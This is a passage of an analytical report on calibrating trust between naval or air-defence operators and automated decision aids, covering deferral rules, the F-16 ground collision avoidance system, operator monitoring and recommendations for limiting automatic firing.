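Operators also need to know the sources behind a label, and so does anyone who acts on an operator's report. A captain usually hears an aid's output from someone else, and so relies on what Lee and See call meta trust, which is trust that a colleague's trust in the automation is appropriate. When an operator reports "hostile", the captain has to know whether the operator checked other evidence or only read the label aloud. If the operator only read it aloud, the report adds no evidence beyond the display.

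An aid's stated confidence is useful if it matches results, so about 80% of the tracks it labels with 80% confidence should be labelled correctly. People can use this information when the display makes it easy to see. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, researchers showed more reliable sources at a different brightness, and participants gave those sources more weight. But displays can also raise trust for bad reasons. More realistic images led people to rely more on a target-detection aid, and detailed pictures made pilots more likely to follow advice blindly. CSET similarly warns that language models can present wrong information confidently and may also fabricate justifications for it.

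The last requirement is practice with the aid's failures. Operators who have only seen an aid succeed have had no chance to learn what its errors look like. In the experiments Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant error, and people kept using faulty automation if they knew about the fault in advance. Training should therefore show failures in enough variety for crews to learn the pattern. A little manual work also helps; in one flight simulation, participants who took over a monitoring task for ten minutes were substantially better afterwards at detecting automation failures.

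Choosing naturally suspicious operators is unlikely to replace this training. In one study, the group generally more prone to complacency about automation detected 53.4% of failures, compared with 18.7% for the less prone group. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

Some aids are too complicated for any of this to work. A simpler aid may then do better, even if it is less accurate by itself. Suppose operators can only follow an opaque aid that is right 90% of the time. If they had a simpler aid that was right 87% of the time, and understood it well enough to correct half of its errors while overruling only 1% of its correct labels, they would be right about 93% of the time.

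### What the machine needs to know

*Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) describes an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander called a staff member to make sure he had noticed it, because the system didn't show whether he had. A commander with many subordinates cannot check this for every event, but software might be able to.

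Mutual trust would require software to estimate the operator's workload, what the operator already knows and how likely the operator is to get a given kind of case wrong. Workload is the easiest to estimate, since a console can count open tracks and unanswered prompts. Knowledge is harder, because the console can log that an operator opened a track's altitude readings but not that the operator understood them. On Vincennes, the coordinator may have looked at a rising altitude and still reported a descent.

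To estimate how likely an operator is to make an error, a machine needs a record of how that operator, or others with similar training, performed on similar tracks under a similar load. Researchers use the term "artificial trust" for a machine's estimate of when it can rely on a person. In a simple version, the software starts with an expected success rate and updates it after each result. If it starts with the equivalent of eight successes in ten and the operator then gets nine out of ten right, the estimate rises to 17 in 20, or 85%.

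In a paper on automation in future air transport, Chancey, Politowicz and Le Vie (2021) write that people and automation must each be willing to accept some risk to rely on the other. For software, this can only mean that its designers let it leave a decision to the operator when the operator might be wrong. The people on board bear the risk whether the operator is relying on the software or the software on the operator.

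Learning to defer is a way of training software to make that choice. Developers train it on past cases that record both the operator's decision and the right answer. The software learns to label tracks and to select the ones it should leave to the operator. The selection depends on which of them is more likely to be right, not just on the software's confidence. The software should keep a track if it is 70% likely to be right and the operator 60%, but it should leave the track to the operator if the figures are 90% and 97%.

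The method is difficult to apply in air defence. Nobody may ever learn what an aircraft that turned away had intended, so many past cases have no known right answer to train on. Deferring also adds to the operator's load, and if the software hands over ten hard tracks at once, the operator's accuracy on them may fall well below the 97% the software estimated from quieter days. Operators' performance also changes with practice or fatigue, but the training data stay the same.

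Once it has these estimates, the software needs a rule for when to defer, warn or act. Let q be the chance that action is needed, and r the chance that the operator will take it in time. L is the loss if action was needed and nobody took it, and C is the loss if the software acts needlessly. Leaving aside needless actions by the operator, the software should act by itself only if:

q(1 − r)L > (1 − q)C

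The table shows how high q must be for this to hold.

| Cost of a needless action | Operator cannot act in time | Operator has a 50% chance of acting in time | Operator has a 90% chance of acting in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hundredth of the cost of a missed one | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| Equal to the cost of a missed one | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| Ten times the cost of a missed one | 91% | 95% | 99% |

Below the threshold, a warning may still be worthwhile if the operator has time to respond. A warning that raises the operator's chance of acting from 50% to 90% cuts the expected loss from a missed action by four-fifths, though it also interrupts the operator.

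The table also shows a danger in artificial trust, because software that trusts the operator less acts on weaker evidence. In the middle row, software that wrongly rated a capable crew as unable to respond would act at 51% when it should have waited for 91%. If the action were firing a missile, misjudging the crew could kill as many people as misjudging the aircraft.

### Predictable, directable and on common ground

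Operators and AI need more than estimates to work as a team. Klein and colleagues set out what joint activity requires among people and ask whether machines could meet the same conditions. Joint activity begins with an agreement, often unspoken, to work towards shared goals and to tell the others if one can no longer take part. Gettysburg's IFF would have failed this condition because it stopped working without alerting the watch.

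Operators and AI must also be predictable to each other. Klein and colleagues point out that software that adapts to its operator may become harder to predict, which may make the operator reluctant to adapt in return. This is an argument against software that keeps adjusting how much it does based on its latest estimate of the operator. A compromise would be a few fixed modes that the crew has practised, with a clear signal before the software changes modes.

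Directability means each partner can change what the other is doing as conditions and priorities shift. A commander might set a policy such as "no automatic firing while friendly aircraft are returning", and change it when the last one has landed. Klein and colleagues see such policies as a way to limit software without rewriting its code. The Patriot crew that shot down the F/A-18 could direct their system, but in Scharre's account they misjudged what it would do next.

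Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that partners share and must keep repairing. Software can help by drawing attention to what an operator has missed, but Klein and colleagues warn that alarms with fixed thresholds usually sound too early or too late. For example, an alarm that sounds when an aircraft comes within 20 miles is useless if the crew is already discussing it, and may be late if they haven't seen it. To time its alarms well, the software needs estimates of the operator's workload and knowledge.

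All this takes time and attention, and the authors listed limiting those demands as a separate challenge. They also doubted that any automation foreseeable at the time could fully enter into the kind of agreement people make. Language models can now discuss a plan in ways that software could not in 2004, but a fluent account of what software will do is not evidence that it will do it.

### The F-16 that takes control from its pilot

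Fighter pilots already accept one system that overrides them. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and hands control back. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying working aircraft into the ground. Some had become disoriented, and others had blacked out in a hard turn.

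Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that warnings had not solved the problem because they were prone to false alarms and could not help an unconscious pilot. Pilots also have very little time to react. Fighter Sweep, a blog by military pilots, describes a student's dive in which the aircraft could have gone from 17,000 feet to the ground in about 15 seconds. The collision avoidance system began its recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots.

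The designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, to not impede the mission, and to avoid the collision. To find out when a recovery would feel premature, they had test pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at the last moment they found comfortable. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The software has to start its recovery between that moment and the last moment when the aircraft's hardest pull-up would still clear the ground. The designers call this interval the nuisance budget and measured it in seconds, whereas earlier systems had used height.

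The software in effect estimates whether the pilot will act, without needing a heart monitor or a record of the pilot's skill. If a competent, conscious pilot would already have pulled up, it can infer that this one probably will not.

The system also informs the pilot through two arrowheads on the display, which move together as the aircraft nears the point of recovery so that the pilot can anticipate it. The recovery is a wings-level pull-up at five times the force of gravity, as pilots are trained to do. Pilots can switch the system off, and Defence Blog reports that they can also override it.

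Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who gave the lack of false alarms as the main reason for their trust. They also mentioned the arrowheads, the familiar manoeuvre and having seen the system work. Test pilots know far more about the system than most of its users. Still, Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed ordinary F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study and found that the system was generally well received (*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, 2017).

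The Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the counts may come from different times. According to Edwards AFB, one of the pilots was an allied trainee who blacked out and later visited the test squadron. These claims are stronger than Conley's claim about aircraft saved by AI warnings in the Iran war, because an aircraft diving with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly crash without the system. The often quoted figure of 98% is weaker because it isn't a measured success rate. Lyons and colleagues describe it as the share of past accidents that the designers meant the system to prevent.

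A safety system can also encourage risk-taking. Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots might fly more aggressively if they believed the system would always save them. They also worried that pilots might misuse the arrowhead display, which helps them calibrate their trust in the system, to judge how low they could go.

### Why ground collision is a special case

Auto GCAS belongs in the top row of the earlier table. By the time it acts, a crash is nearly certain and the pilot has almost no time left. Missing a necessary pull-up is usually fatal, which is far worse than the few seconds usually lost to a needless one. The designers can also specify the task, because avoiding the ground is a goal on every mission and the terrain does not change in response to the software. Auto GCAS needs only predictions based on physical laws. CSET distinguishes these from predictions about people, for which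 accurate models and direct observations are lacking.

Deciding whether to fire on an unidentified aircraft needs both kinds, and may involve a situation that nobody listed. Once the software has fired a missile, it cannot hand control back to the operator as it could with a control stick. If shooting down an airliner counts as ten times worse than missing an attacker, the software would need at least a 91% probability that the aircraft was hostile before firing, even when the crew had no time to act. Few sources of identification can provide that level of certainty.

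Other parts of command and control, such as the Mode 5 lock on missile launches that Eyer described, resemble ground collision more closely. Software might also pause an order to fire on a track number that the crew has not discussed. A two-second pause would usually do little harm, but it could lead to the loss of the ship if a cruise missile were seconds from impact. Navies might also be able to use the designers' method. Officers could run simulated attacks and mark the last moment at which they would still want to decide for themselves. A navy could then set an automatic warning for just after that moment, as the Air Force did with the pull-up.

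### Whether "trust" is the right word

One objection is that machines can neither trust nor deserve trust, because they have no intentions and cannot answer for what they do. Balis and O'Neill cite Joanna Bryson, who argues that nobody needs to trust AI, since engineers can design it so that people remain accountable for its failures. On this view, "reliance" is a better word than "trust".

Balis and O'Neill keep the word "trust" but reduce it to expectations about how the AI will perform, without assuming a motive. That is enough for calibration, since the calculations above stay the same if "trust" is replaced with "expected accuracy". For the machine's side, "expected accuracy" is the better term, because estimating an operator's success rate involves no feeling of vulnerability. For the operator's side, "reliance" alone is not enough, because it describes only what the crew did. A navy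 also needs to know what the crew expected, since a crew that follows an aid only because it has no time will behave differently when it has more.

Calling an AI a "teammate" carries a greater risk. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of the same report, cites the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who thinks the word misleads users about what software can do and prefers terms such as "supertools". The committee replied that armed forces have long worked with animals, and that calling something a team member does not give it the same authority or responsibility as a person. This is a fair answer about authority, but the word could still mislead users about what the software can do. A dog handler spends months learning what the animal can and cannot do, while an operator may have to work with a new version of an aid after a software update.

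Bryson's point about answerability applies whichever word people use. If software fires because its estimate of the crew fell below a threshold, someone chose that threshold. A commander could sign for it, as commanders already do for rules of engagement, so that investigators have a person to question.

### Watching the operators

A machine that estimates an operator's likely error has to observe the operator, and being watched could undermine the trust the machine is meant to support. Sailors may suspect that a record of missed alarms will affect their promotion. They could then open every track for a second to look attentive, which would ruin the estimate and waste their time.

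The software's assessment of an operator can also be wrong, and acting on it can prevent its correction. If the software stops giving an operator hard tracks after two early mistakes, the operator has no chance to show improvement. Lee and See describe the same loop in the other direction, in which people avoid a system they distrust, and so trust and use it even less.

A service could limit the damage by using only data that consoles already need, such as open tracks and unanswered prompts, and by keeping the estimates out of personnel files. It could show operators their own estimates and let them correct obvious errors, for instance by marking that a colleague is already handling a track. The software should also keep passing some hard cases to every operator during exercises. A captain may still have a legitimate reason to want to know which operator keeps missing things. For many purposes,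 though, the software need not judge individuals. Auto GCAS is based on how competent pilots generally behave, and a prompt that appears when nobody has opened a fast-approaching track would work the same way.

### Calibrating before the attack

Trust changes slowly compared with the pace of an air attack. Lee and See report that trust falls and recovers gradually after a fault, following a roughly exponential curve. Suppose that with each track, the operator's estimate of an aid's accuracy moves a fifth of the way towards the true figure. If jamming cuts the aid's accuracy from 95% to 60%, the operator still expects about 71% after five tracks. At two minutes per track, that adjustment takes ten minutes, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide.

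Nobody can expect a crew to calibrate its trust during an engagement. The National Academies' chapter lists five conditions that a NATO working group set for meaningful human control: freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system, time to engage with it and change its behaviour, an adequate understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. An operator with 15 seconds to veto a Patriot launch may have the first two and lack the rest. Lee and See recommend giving automation final authority over some time-critical decisions. The example of ground collision avoidance supports this where a needless action does little harm, but it does not support letting automation fire on aircraft whose identity is in doubt.

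People can still control the software earlier, by deciding who may use it and when. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which units may use a decision aid, and prepare their forces to adjust its settings as conditions change. In 2003, such a limit might have allowed Patriot's automatic mode only during a confirmed ballistic missile attack and away from the return routes of friendly aircraft.

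CSET also wants operators in lethal operations to pass examinations for their role. To test calibration, an examination would need to include some wrong labels and score both automation bias and algorithm aversion. Units would go through certification repeatedly because software and crews change. Several people on Gettysburg had part of the right answer, so certifying the whole watch team would have made more sense than testing its members individually.

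Another recommendation is to appoint an officer in each unit to spread knowledge of AI and report problems, and to keep records of system flaws and user mistakes. If those records also covered near misses and the conditions around them, they would give operators the history they need. Crews would have to be able to contribute safely, or they would report the software's faults but not their own.

CSET bases these recommendations on analysis rather than a trial. Limits on use also depend on someone noticing that conditions have changed, which Gettysburg's watch failed to do. A limit therefore needs a default action for conditions that nobody listed. For a planned strike, the default can be to stop and check. A ship that may be under missile attack has no harmless default, so its captain has to decide beforehand whether the software should hold fire or shoot when the software's reliability is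 unknown.
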